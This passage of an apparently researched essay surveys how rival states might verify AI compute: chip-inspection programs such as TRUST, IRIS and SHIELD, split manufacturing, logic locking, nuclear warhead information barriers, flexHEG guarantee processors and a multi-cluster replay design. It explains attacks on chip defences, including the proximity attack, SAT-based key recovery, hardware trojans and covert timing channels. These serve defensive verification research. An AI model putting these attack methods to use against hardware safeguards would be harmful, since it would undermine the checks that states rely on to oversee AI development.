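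More is public about the X-ray work. Stanford Synchrotron Radiation Lightsource's *X-ray Nanotomography Imaging for Circuit Integrity* (2011) describes three-dimensional images of a 90-nanometre chip with a resolution of 30 nanometres. The microscope could see only a small block of the chip at a time, so the team had to combine many blocks. Martz, Kallman and colleagues (2013), in *X-ray Nanoscope for Electronics Assurance*, estimate the time for a whole chip as

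time = seconds per view × views per block × (chip area / block area).

Imaging a chip of four square centimetres in blocks 27 micrometres wide would take about six years, at 100 views per block and 3.5 seconds per view. The researchers hoped to reduce this to four months by taking ten two-second views of each block. An H100 die would take about 12 years at the first rate and more than eight months at the second. The microscope that DARPA bought for this work had a resolution of 50 nanometres at the magnification used for these estimates, too coarse for the H100's finest wiring.

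When TRUST's funding ended, DARPA gave the microscope to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In an email that Martz and colleagues reproduce, program manager Kerry Bernstein wrote that the instrument needed more work before anyone could use it for routine reverse engineering.

IARPA's RAVEN program (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics), which began in the mid-2010s, aimed to image every layer of a square centimetre of a 10-nanometre chip within 25 days. At that rate, one instrument would need nearly seven months to image an area the size of an H100 die, or about a month if seven laboratories split the work.

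One IARPA-funded approach combines an electron microscope with X-ray detection. The researchers deposit a thin layer of metal on the chip and aim a narrow electron beam at it. The metal gives off X-rays, which pass through the wiring to superconducting detectors that measure the energy of each X-ray photon. The instrument fits in an ordinary laboratory and does not consume the sample. In *Nanoscale X-ray Tomography of Integrated Circuits using a Hybrid Electron/X-ray Microscope*, Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues cite the limited resolution and scan area of existing X-ray instruments as reasons for developing it. A published reconstruction matched the design file but covered a small region of a chip made with a 130-nanometre process. Synchrotron images are much sharper, but no public result comes close to RAVEN's combined target for speed and area.

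### Recovering the function of an unknown chip

TRUST required a version of the design that the buyer trusted. DARPA's next program, Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS), dropped this requirement. DARPA started IRIS because foreign companies were designing many military parts as well as making them, according to its *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2011), part of the agency's budget request. The military had no method for working out everything such a chip could do. IRIS was supposed to provide one that worked on 32-nanometre chips without damaging them.

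An examiner has to identify the transistors, trace their connections, group them into gates and then recognise larger units such as adders or memory controllers. DARPA's *IRIS* page describes working out the connections as an NP-complete problem, for which no known method is fast in every case. A second part of the program was about estimating a chip's useful life from a small sample.

DARPA's spending on IRIS rose from $10 million in 2010 to a planned $30 million in 2012. By the end of 2011 the researchers had designed their test chips. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2012) lists the next goals as recovering the function of unaltered 45-nanometre chips in 2012 and of altered ones in 2013. DARPA does not appear to have published the results.

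IRIS produced equipment that military laboratories use. DARPA (2014) announced that the research institute SRI International had delivered an optical microscope to a Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana, to help identify counterfeit chips. The microscope scans a chip with a narrow infrared laser, which can pass through silicon. Dialogo Americas reports that Navy and Air Force researchers used IRIS tools together to locate a design fault. Locating a fault in a chip that its owners can test is much easier than finding a hidden function in a rival's chip.

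Researchers have since used improved software to recover complete netlists from layout files for circuits of up to millions of transistors. A netlist shows how the gates connect but not why a designer put them there. An inspector who recovered the netlist of an Ascend chip would still have to understand the purpose of billions of transistors well enough to tell a trojan from a debugging feature.

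### Tagging genuine parts

DARPA's SHIELD program (Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense) targeted counterfeit chips. Counterfeiters commonly take old chips from discarded equipment, re-mark them and sell them as new. SHIELD set out to develop a "dielet", a tiny chip that the manufacturer would put inside the package of a larger one. The dielet has no electrical connection to the main chip and takes its power from a reader held close to the package.

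To check a part, a server sends a random number through the reader and verifies the dielet's encrypted reply. The location checks proposed for AI chips work in a similar way. Sensors on the dielet record signs of tampering, and the dielet is meant to be too fragile to move to another package.

Work began in 2014, and DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2015) reports that the first year produced specifications for power, timing, size and encryption. AFCEA, an association for military communications, later described the program as in its final stages and quoted DARPA manager Serge Leef as saying that a dielet cost less than one cent, compared with at least 25 cents for existing security devices. The dielet measured 0.1 millimetres and contained 100,000 transistors. Chip companies do not appear to have adopted it widely.

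The 2015 budget document describes SHIELD's purpose as authenticating "once-trusted parts". A valid reply shows that the package contains the right dielet but gives no information about the circuits in the main chip. A part would still pass if its designer had put a trojan in the main chip before the packaging plant added the dielet.

### Splitting manufacture between two foundries

A buyer can also try to prevent a trojan by hiding the circuit's purpose from the foundry. IARPA's Trusted Integrated Circuits program, which began in 2011, tried to do this with split manufacturing. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute describes its part in the program as a strategy for making secure chips at advanced foreign factories.

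A chip's transistors are its smallest features and the hardest to make. The wires in the upper layers are wider, so an older foundry can make them. In split manufacturing, the designer divides the layout file in two. An advanced but untrusted foundry receives the part with the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. It builds these on wafers and ships the wafers to a trusted foundry, which adds the upper layers.

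The untrusted foundry can see the individual gates but not all the connections among them. If the wires between *n* outputs and *n* inputs are missing, and each output goes to a different input, there are *n*! ways to pair them. Twenty missing wires allow about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> circuits, and without other information the foundry cannot tell which is real. An attacker who wanted to alter the bit that controls access to protected memory, for example, would not know which storage cell held it.

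The method also makes production harder. The two foundries' layers have to line up precisely, the wafers have to reach the second foundry uncontaminated, and if the finished chips fail, the companies have to work out which foundry's layers are at fault. A team at Cornell University nevertheless reported a working FPGA made by two foundries in 2013.

### The proximity attack

In the same year Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri showed that the visible half of a chip gives away much of the hidden half. Design software puts connected cells close together, because short wires are faster and use less power. An output with a missing wire therefore probably leads to a nearby input. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance from output *i* to input *j*, an attacker can look for the pairing π that minimises the total distance,

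Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *d*(*i*, π(*i*)).

The attacker can also rule out pairings that would create a loop in the logic, overload a gate or take too long to carry a signal. Another clue is that the lower wires often end on the side nearest their destination. In tests on small standard circuits, Rajendran's team connected an average of 96 per cent of the missing wires correctly. Later researchers improved the matching with network algorithms and machine learning.

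This accuracy is much more useful for sabotage than for copying. If each guess had an independent 96 per cent chance of being right, an attacker would get three chosen wires right 88 per cent of the time, which might be enough to place a trojan. Someone copying the circuit would have to get 1,000 wires right, and the chance of that is about 2 in 10<sup>18</sup>.

Designers can respond by making distance a less reliable guide to which wires connect. Rajendran's team swapped the positions of some connections so that the nearest partner was often the wrong one. Designers can also move cells away from those they would normally sit beside, or route more wires through the trusted upper layers. These changes tend to lengthen wires, which slows the chip and increases its power use.

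Imeson and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in 2013. They assumed that the foundry already has the full netlist, perhaps from an earlier chip, and tried to stop the foundry from matching the gates in the netlist to those on the wafer. The designer hides enough wires that every gate looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others. For *k* = 50, an attacker who picks one candidate at random has a 2 per cent chance of altering the intended gate. The attacker could alter all 50, but the trojan would be larger and easier to find.

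Even perfectly hiding a chip's function from an untrusted foundry would not prevent every attack. The foundry can weaken transistors so that the chip fails early, even if it doesn't know what those transistors do. It can also substitute a whole die if it has access to the chip again after the trusted foundry has finished.

### Logic locking

Logic locking also hides a chip's function, but one foundry makes the whole chip. The designer adds gates that depend on a secret key, and the circuit works correctly only after the designer, or someone the designer trusts, loads the key into the chip's memory.

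A simple version inserts an XOR gate into an existing wire. One input is the original signal and the other is a bit of the key. If the bit is 0, the signal passes unchanged, and if it is 1, the gate inverts the signal. The designer can put inverters elsewhere to compensate, so the type of gate does not reveal the correct bit. If *C*(*x*) is the correct output for input *x*, and *L*(*x*, *k*) is the locked chip's output with key *k*, the right key *k*\* satisfies

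*L*(*x*, *k*\*) = *C*(*x*) for every *x*.

A 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, far too many to try one at a time. A foundry without the key cannot copy the product or be sure which internal conditions are rare enough to make a good trigger.

In 2015 Subramanyan, Ray and Malik published an attack that uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver instead of trying the keys individually. A SAT solver is a program that looks for values that make a set of logical conditions true. The attacker needs the locked netlist, which a foundry can recover from the layout file, and a working chip with the key loaded, which anyone can buy if the product is on general sale.

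The solver first finds an input *x* and two keys *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> for which

*L*(*x*, *k*<sub>1</sub>) ≠ *L*(*x*, *k*<sub>2</sub>).

At least one of the keys must be wrong. The attacker gives *x* to the working chip, records the correct output and adds a condition that any candidate key must produce that output for *x*. This eliminates every key that doesn't, often a huge number at once. The solver then looks for another input on which two remaining keys disagree. When no such input exists, all the remaining keys make the circuit behave identically, and any of them will unlock it.

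If each test eliminated half of the remaining keys, 128 tests would be enough for a 128-bit key. Subramanyan and colleagues tried the attack on 441 circuits that used six kinds of locking, and unlocked 95 per cent of them. The attack can still be slow on circuits that are hard for a solver, such as large multipliers. An accelerator has thousands of multipliers, but an attacker could analyse them one at a time.

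Defenders then designed locks that give the attacker very little information from each test. In schemes such as SARLock and Anti-SAT, both from 2016, an input rules out only one or a few wrong keys. If each test eliminates one key, a lock with *n* key bits can require up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 tests. But each wrong key also corrupts very few outputs, so a copied chip with the wrong key might work almost perfectly. The attacker may also be able to identify the locking circuit and remove it. Combining such a lock with an older one causes more errors when the key is wrong, but later attacks find a key that is correct for nearly all inputs.

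Stripped-functionality logic locking, published in 2017, addresses the removal problem by altering the main circuit so that it gives wrong outputs for certain secret inputs. A separate circuit corrects these errors when it has the key, so removing that circuit leaves a faulty chip. In 2019 Sirone and Subramanyan showed that the altered logic could reveal the secret inputs. They recovered the key for about four in five of their test circuits, in most of those cases without using a working chip.

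Another defence is to block the test circuitry that lets an attacker set and read the chip's internal storage cells. This makes the SAT attack harder, but it also hinders honest engineers, as it did with Intel's random number generator. An attacker with the right laboratory equipment may instead use a laser to read the key through the back of the chip.

The history of attacks and repairs supports an early warning from Wilt and colleagues that obscuring a design is not enough against an adversary with a state's resources. They wanted prevention to rest on known technical limits, as modern encryption does. Locking is more convincing for a rare military chip than for a commercial accelerator, because the foundry may never obtain a working copy of the military chip.

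### Building security into design tools

Companies often leave out such defences because they lack the specialists or do not want to pay for the extra circuitry. *DARPA Doubles Down on Chip-Level Cybersecurity* (Elinoff, 2020) describes the central aim of DARPA's Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon program (AISS) as automating the work of securing a chip. DARPA (2019) quotes Leef as saying that AISS would help designers choose defences according to the likely attacks and their costs. The program also covered methods for checking the origin and integrity of ready-made circuit blocks.

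In 2020, DARPA chose teams led by the design-software company Synopsys and the defence company Northrop Grumman. It wanted to cut the time needed to turn an outline of a chip into protected hardware description code from a year to a week. No final evaluation appears to be public.

SAHARA (Structured Array Hardware for Automatically Realized Applications), which DARPA announced with Intel in 2021, used structured chips rather than the ordinary chips that SHIELD, AISS and the earlier programs dealt with. A structured chip starts as a regular array of prefabricated circuits, and the designer gives it its function by customising a few layers of connections. Structured chips are usually faster and more efficient than FPGAs and cheaper to design than fully custom chips.

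SAHARA was meant to automate the conversion of FPGA designs into structured chips, cutting design time by 60 per cent and power use by half. University teams were to add and test protections against reverse engineering. The factory that makes the array learns little about the finished circuit if a separate, trusted factory adds the final connections, but a factory that does both can see the whole circuit unless the chip has another defence, such as locking. Intel was selling structured chips before SAHARA, so their commercial use is not a result of the program. DARPA does not appear to have published final results for SAHARA.

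### What an inspector could use

The detection tools have reached government laboratories, and companies already sell structured chips and chips with camouflaged circuits. Nobody appears to have announced an accelerator that uses split manufacturing or logic locking. An inspector's choice depends mainly on who designed the chip:

| Method | Inspector's side designed the chip, untrusted foundry made it | Rival controlled both design and manufacture |
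|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the layout (TRUST, RAVEN) | Can expose the foundry's changes, within the limits of imaging | Can expose departures from a layout the rival provides, but not a trojan already in it |
| Recovery of function (IRIS) | Seldom necessary | Could expose the designer's trojan, but unproven on an accelerator |
| Authentication tags (SHIELD) | Can reveal later substitution | Can reveal later substitution if the inspector controls the tags and keys |
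| Split manufacturing and structured chips | Can make it harder for the foundry to choose a target | No protection, because the designer knows the whole circuit |
| Logic locking | Can make it harder for the foundry to choose a target | No protection, because the designer has the key |

TRUST's methods fit best when an American inspector examines H100s in a Chinese laboratory. Nvidia could supply the correct layout, and the inspector would mainly need to know whether someone had altered or replaced the silicon. Only IRIS addressed the problem an inspector would face with an Ascend made by SMIC, and its public results are the furthest from a solution.

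TRUST's approach to evidence is also useful for inspections. Wilt and colleagues rejected a supplier's past good behaviour as grounds for trust, because an adversary may leave many chips untouched and alter the one that matters. By the same reasoning, finding a clean chip in last year's inspection would not show that this year's delivery is clean.

The methods that hide a chip's function could help an inspector who has to send a design to a foreign foundry. But the inspected state would then have to admit a replay machine whose function its own experts could not fully determine from the silicon. A locked chip might even have a second key that activates a leak. The state could reasonably demand the complete wiring and every key before letting the machine near its model weights, but this would reveal the hidden information to the party most likely to want to tamper with the machine.

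## Attempts to build chips that rival states can both trust

Rival states could drop many precautions if they had a replay machine that both trusted. Since the late 1980s, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried to build a mutually trusted device for a much simpler task. A treaty that limits warheads may require an inspector to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead and not a dummy. A detector can recognise a warhead by the gamma rays and neutrons it gives off, but the full readings could also reveal the weapon's design.

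### Information barriers

An information barrier processes radiation readings but shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a red or green light. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two kinds of test. An attribute test checks for agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. A template test compares the object's readings with those recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as real, for example one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. The template test takes minutes instead of hours and needs only a simple detector, but the recorded readings are secret.

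The inspector needs confidence that the device works properly and that nobody has tampered with it, and checking this is called authentication. The inspected state needs confidence that the device is safe to use near weapons and will not store or transmit secrets, and checking that is called certification. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, point out that certification also gives the inspected state a good opportunity to tamper, because it may take the equipment apart without the inspector present. After the measurement, the inspected state has a reason to keep the device, because it may still contain secrets. A replay machine that has held a model's weights would cause the same problem.

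Inspectors have little reason to trust a result from a device they cannot check. Princeton University's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019) describes a visit to the United States in the early 2000s, when the Americans showed Russian inspectors a green light as confirmation that some weapon components were real. One of the Russians said it proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery.

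The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026, avoided most of this difficulty by measuring very little. Its inspectors used neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. Vavrek and colleagues write that the inspected state received the equipment 30 days in advance, could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, and stored it between inspections. To check the counters themselves, the inspectors mostly confirmed that they responded to a known source. Those rules were acceptable for a simple counter, but Vavrek and colleagues expect a device that measures warheads directly to need much stricter ones.

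They propose a test for tampering that happens while the inspected state has the equipment. Beforehand, the inspector runs the device with a secret random sequence of settings and records the outputs. After getting the device back, the inspector repeats the sequence and looks for statistically significant differences. In a demonstration with a gamma-ray detector, the method detected two kinds of software tampering. One counted a tenth of the gamma rays twice, which could let a state remove a tenth of a warhead's nuclear material unnoticed. Like side-channel fingerprinting, the test would miss a trojan that was there from the start.

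### Random choice between identical devices

The inspector can avoid taking away a device that has handled secrets by examining others of the same kind. Suppose that there are *N* supposedly identical devices. The parties choose one at random for the measurement, and the inspector takes *m* of the others home and dismantles them. The inspected state can dismantle some too. If someone has altered *k* of the devices, the chance that the measurement uses an altered one while the inspector dismantles only sound ones is

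(*k*/*N*) × C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N* − 1, *m*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is again the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With ten devices, of which the inspector dismantles five, the cheat's best option is to alter just one, which gives a 10 per cent chance of success. Altering three reduces it to 5 per cent, because the inspector will probably dismantle one of them.

The parties would also have to prevent anyone from swapping the chosen device afterwards, and the examiners would have to be able to recognise an alteration. As with accelerators, choosing devices at random does not help against a trojan that the designer put in every device, unless the examiners can find it. Arms-control researchers have therefore tried to make the electronics simple enough for examiners to understand completely.

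### The UK–Norway exercises

Britain and Norway began working together on warhead verification in 2007. Kütt and Glaser describe this as the first attempt by a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons to develop an information barrier. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles, with the Norwegians playing the owners of a fictional nuclear weapon and the British playing inspectors from a country that had none. Radioactive cobalt-60 stood in for the nuclear material, so the teams could practise without risking real secrets. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how to let inspectors into a sensitive site.

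The project produced two devices. The first confirmed the presence of cobalt-60, and the second measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes, which helps distinguish weapons material from other plutonium. The partners published the software and circuit diagrams. The data processor in the second device was the ATmega2560, an inexpensive commercial chip, so the diagrams showed how it connected to the other parts but not what was inside it.

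Earlier American devices had been more complicated. One used five computers, and another ran a version of Windows XP. Glaser told Princeton University that designers kept adding features until nobody completely understood the device. The university's article includes the British–Norwegian design among those that failed because they were too complex. Kütt and Glaser concluded that, after about 30 years of research, nobody had demonstrated an information barrier that both sides would accept.

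### A detector built on a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor later used in home computers and arcade games. They argue that the chip's makers could hardly have hidden a flaw suited to an inspection device that nobody had yet specified. The chip is also simple, with only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed it, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors.

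The prototype uses an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s and two custom circuit cards connected to an ordinary gamma-ray detector. It sorts 262,144 gamma rays into 256 channels by energy, and then merges these into 12 broad bands. If *M<sub>i</sub>* is the count in band *i* and *T<sub>i</sub>* is the template's count, it calculates

χ² = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*M<sub>i</sub>* − *T<sub>i</sub>*)² / *T<sub>i</sub>*.

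A low value means the object matches the template. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100 for their tests, but in practice the two states would negotiate it.

They made 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source that matched the template and 150 of the same source with a little caesium-137 added. The χ² values clearly separated the two groups. Each measurement would take two to three minutes at the count rate they expect in a real inspection. The program is about 4,000 bytes, and Princeton University says the design costs about $250.

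These results are good evidence that a very simple processor can do the job, but weaker evidence that rivals would trust the device, since the tests used laboratory sources and did not include an attempt to defeat it. Inspectors would also have to check the device's other parts, including a chip that digitises the detector's signals. A state could also make a new chip with a trojan and print an old date on it. Kütt and Glaser therefore plan to look for ways to confirm a chip's age or to compare its circuit with the known design using X-rays.

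The argument from age only partly applies to accelerators. The H100 went on sale before Shavit published the idea of replaying training segments on trusted chips, so its designers are unlikely to have built in a trojan specifically to defeat replays. But an intelligence agency might have wanted a general backdoor to control the chip, which it could later use against a replay. Production also continued after the proposal, so inspectors would need reliable evidence of when each chip was made.

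### Inspections without a processor

Some researchers have gone further and removed the processor. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shines pulses of neutrons through an object. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, and fast neutrons reach the detector before slow ones. A capacitor charges steadily after each pulse, so its voltage indicates how much time has passed. The circuit uses this voltage to let through only signals that arrive in agreed time windows, and a row of lights displays the count.

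The circuit has about 500 separate parts, each large enough to X-ray or test individually, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal. It distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still tamper with a part during manufacture or shipping. They have not worked out a certification procedure, and the detector, power supply and cables would need checking too.

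They say that current inspection techniques cannot confirm that millions of transistors, at a scale of about 50 nanometres, contain no hidden logic. This is fair when the inspector has no layout to trust, but a little too pessimistic when the inspector has a correct layout and can destroy some chips. For example, the Bochum team found all ten changes planted in the layout of a 40-nanometre chip.

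Other methods compare objects physically. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used neutrons and non-electronic detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*). This approach is unlikely to help with a replay, because recomputing a checkpoint takes a vast amount of arithmetic, which requires chips.

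### The source of a pessimistic claim

Cankaya supports the case against mutually trusted chips by quoting a claim from "one review" that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The link in the paper appears to lead to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), which is a research article, not a review. The article presents a way to protect warhead secrets without relying on electronics or software. Its case for this method is stronger if electronics are hard to trust, although that does not make the quoted claim wrong.

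Later work in arms control supports the claim. Vavrek and colleagues still described authentication as an open problem in 2024. But the claim is about proof, and inspectors may be able to accept less than that. Engineers can prove that a small circuit design follows a set of rules, and examiners can compare a chip with that design, though they may overlook a subtle change. Together, these steps give some confidence, and how much is enough depends on what the chip does and how serious a mistake would be.

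### Verifying manufacture in layers

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to advanced chips. Its threat model covers every stage from design to manufacture and identifies the attacks that would have the greatest impact. The paper concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of defence, with the most demanding checks for the most critical chips. Neutral authorities would carry out verification, and companies would share manufacturing data in ways that protected their trade secrets.

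Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each miss 30 per cent of trojans, together they miss only 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7 per cent. But a trojan that the designer put in the layout file would pass all three if the first check compared the masks with that file, the second compared the silicon with it and the third tracked the wafers. An inspector who distrusts the designer therefore needs at least one layer that checks the layout against something else, such as the description code.

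A neutral authority could be hard to set up. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it as extremely difficult to find or create an organisation that all the major powers would trust to inspect AI development. An authority that inspected a chip factory might be easier to set up because it would not see anyone's models, but it would see valuable manufacturing secrets. A joint team of examiners from both rivals could replace the neutral authority if the foundry agreed to admit them.

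Baker and colleagues write that such checks require matching a scanned chip layout to its description code, which they list as an open research problem. They also call for open, thoroughly vetted designs for an accelerator's main security features: secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved firmware; confidential computing, which protects data from the computer's owner while the chip processes it; and tamper-proofing. Chip companies would then have to adopt these designs in their leading products.

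A chip company would be more willing to publish only the security circuits than the whole accelerator. But these circuits would share a die with billions of secret transistors. A trojan elsewhere on the die might read the security circuits' keys or change their outputs, so inspectors would have to confirm that the rest of the chip could not interfere. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, methods that use chips or attached devices could still be circumvented. They also warn that accelerators without secure features may need replacing.

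### Open security chips

A separate security chip is easier to examine than a few circuits inside an accelerator. The best-known open design is OpenTitan, which Google announced in 2019. lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, manages the project. An OpenTitan chip is a root of trust, meaning that it stores keys and checks a computer's firmware before the main processor runs it. The hardware description code and much of the software are public. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton began making production OpenTitan chips in 2025. Caliptra is a similar open design that chip companies can build into larger data-centre chips.

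An open design lets both states study the same code, run their own proofs and discuss any suspicious circuit in public, but it does not show that a finished chip matches the code. Foundries usually keep the details of their standard cells and memory blocks confidential, so part of the layout may remain secret even when the design is open. Dorschel's team designed a look-alike backdoor for Ibex, OpenTitan's main processor, so anyone adapting OpenTitan for an arms-control agreement would have good reason to ban look-alike cells.

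A root of trust could confirm that a replay machine started with the right firmware, but it would not check the accelerator's arithmetic. It could also sign the machine's report, which would prove which device produced the result but not that the result is correct.

### A guard beside the accelerator

Petrie and colleagues propose the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in which each accelerator shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a small trusted chip called a "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor, which can record, encrypt and sign it. The processor could report, for example, that a model's training had used less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the keys and can also permanently disable the accelerator.

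The guarantee processor would be fully open to study, and all the states involved would monitor its supply chain. The accelerator could stay secret. This division is sensible because the guarantee processor controls the accelerator's connection to the outside, so any data the accelerator leaked would have to get past it. The guarantee processor could record the accelerator's inputs and outputs but would not automatically detect wrong arithmetic, so someone would still have to redo the calculations to check them.

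The design also creates a new target, because an attacker who put a trojan in the guarantee processor or extracted its signing key could produce false reports that looked genuine. Other proposals also depend on a trusted monitor. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* mentions small chips inside the accelerator's package that would monitor its memory traffic.

Optional enforcement features may be the hardest part to accept. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could require firmware updates at regular intervals, such as every three months, and disable its accelerator without them. Whoever approved the updates could then shut down a country's accelerators by withholding them. China summoned Nvidia over much less specific fears about the H20 chip. The proposal allows a group of states to control the rules jointly, and states could choose a version that can only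 report.

### The dispute over mutual trust

Several groups think jointly trusted hardware can be built. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of flexHEG is technically feasible, though early versions might be less secure. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing accelerators. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that states could verify AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way to do this would be to combine special-purpose verification devices with a data centre that both sides had checked. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* argues that a verifiable supply chain for secure chips is achievable.

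Proponents argue that this is an easier problem than the one buyers of commercial chips usually face, because a verification chip can be small and have a fixed purpose. Its designers can publish everything and choose an older manufacturing process that is easier to image. Both states can watch production and take random chips home to dismantle. No law of physics prevents this, and imaging experiments on older chips suggest that much of it is practical. However, the estimates that it would take a few years are forecasts, and the time needed for design and testing does not include the time that two rival security services might need to accept the result.

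Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to developing general-purpose processors and accelerators that both rivals can trust. One reason is that a defender would have to prove that nothing malicious is hidden in the chip, even against very resourceful attackers. Cankaya cites dopant trojans as an example, calling them nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy. The images by Sugawara's team show that this claim is too strong, though their method would be expensive to apply to a whole advanced chip.

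Two further reasons are more persuasive. The first is that the processor's connections must also be trustworthy. A device that reads data from an optical cable contains a complex signal-processing chip to turn light into bits, and that chip could hide a trojan even if the main processor had none. The second is that Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy in weeks or months using existing parts, whereas securing the supply chain for such chips takes years, even when only one country has to trust them.

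Cankaya and the optimists both rely on joint inspection of some parts, but the optimists want to extend it to a small digital chip. In Cankaya's alternative, each side relies on its own digital machines. The parts that both sides must be able to inspect are mostly simple optical ones, such as a splitter made by fusing glass fibres, which an examiner can check with a microscope. If states wanted an agreement next year, Cankaya's advice would be the safer basis for planning. With five or ten years to prepare, they could reasonably fund research on small open chips as well, because a successful one would simplify later agreements.

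### How large a chip could both sides check?

How practical joint inspection is depends largely on the chip's size. To give an idea of the scale, the table shows how long an examiner would take at one second per part, though software works much faster.

| Device | Parts to check | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|
| Analog information barrier | About 500 components | 8 minutes |
| MOS 6502 | 4,237 transistors | 71 minutes |
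| Bochum team's 28-nanometre chip | 1,467,851 standard cells | 17 days |
| H100 | About 80 billion transistors | 2,500 years |

The 28-nanometre chip is a reasonable guide to what two states could check jointly today. The Bochum team needed less than two days of microscope and computing time to check it, and avoiding look-alike cells should make the remaining trojans easier to see. Each state could repeat the work in its own laboratory on chips from the same delivery. An H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as a 6502.

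A chip as simple as the 6502 could not replay training. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 420 billion operations per token. The 6502 runs at about one million clock cycles a second. Even if it could do one operation per cycle, which it can't, a single token would take nearly five days, and one training step can involve millions of tokens. An H100 at 40 per cent of its maximum 16-bit speed would take about a millisecond per token.

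Many small accelerators might do better. If an H100 contains 500 million standard cells, as in the earlier imaging estimate, it would take about 340 chips the size of the Bochum one to match it. Their older manufacturing process would make them slower, and both sides would have to check their memory and connections too. But because the chips would all be identical, examiners could dismantle a random sample instead of checking every one. Nobody appears to have built such a machine, and it would have the same rounding problem as any new design.

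Even a guard chip may be too large to check easily. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators. A common encryption circuit processes 16 bytes at a time, so at one block per cycle and a billion cycles a second, it could encrypt 16 gigabytes a second. A guarantee processor that encrypted all of the H100's traffic would need about 56 of these circuits, as well as very fast connections. A chip that only compared two checkpoints could be much slower and far smaller. Both states might come to trust its comparison, but the recomputed checkpoint would still have to come from an accelerator that at least one of them distrusted.

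## Replaying on several machines that distrust each other

Cankaya proposes replaying the computation on several machines instead of relying on a chip that all parties trust. Only one party needs to trust each machine, and a verdict counts only if the machines agree. The system is described in a working paper, and nobody appears to have built it. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a blog post that explains the design to non-specialists, says that many parts still need extensive work.

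### From challenge to verdict

The replay takes place in a sealed room inside the inspected state's data centre. The inspected state, the inspector and a third party each have a small cluster of computers there, and Cankaya thinks the whole room might need only three server racks. The inspector already holds hashes of the state's records. A check then has seven steps:

1. The inspector sends in a challenge that lists the hashes of the records to check.
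2. The inspected state supplies those records, a description of their contents and the settings that the clusters need to repeat the work.
3. Every cluster receives an identical copy and checks it against the hashes.
4. Each cluster repeats the computation and compares the result with the recorded one.
5. Each cluster checks whether the agreement allowed the work, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
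6. The clusters compare their verdicts.
7. If the verdicts agree, a short message leaves the room and both sides receive it. If there is no problem, the message may contain only the challenged hashes.

The settings include the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the state divided the work among its chips, and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya says only the last changes from moment to moment during inference, so the state has little extra to log.

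Requiring all clusters to agree protects the inspector from false acceptance. A favourable verdict cannot leave the room unless the inspector's own cluster also accepts, so the inspector does not have to trust the others. The inspector's cluster handles the inspected state's secrets, so the state relies on controlling everything that leaves the room to prevent leaks.

### Splitters and one-way links

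Optical splitters give every cluster the same input and show both sides the same output. Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to swap, so that either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

The inspector's challenges enter through a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. The inspected state can also attach splitters to the link to check that no light travels backwards.

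Outgoing messages need more care, because the inspector's cluster could hide information in the timing or wavelength of its light pulses. The inspected state therefore converts each message into an electrical signal and re-sends it with its own laser, at a time the inspector's cluster does not control. This removes any hidden signal but also lets the state alter the message. Another splitter returns a copy of the re-sent message to the inspector's cluster, which can check that the message has not changed.

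If the inspector's cluster digitally signs each message, the inspector's government can also detect alterations, and it would notice if an expected message never arrived. But for the similar devices that tap the network, Cankaya says nobody has yet designed an alarm channel that is secure enough against a hostile state to report when two processors disagree.

### Hiding the answer from the accelerator

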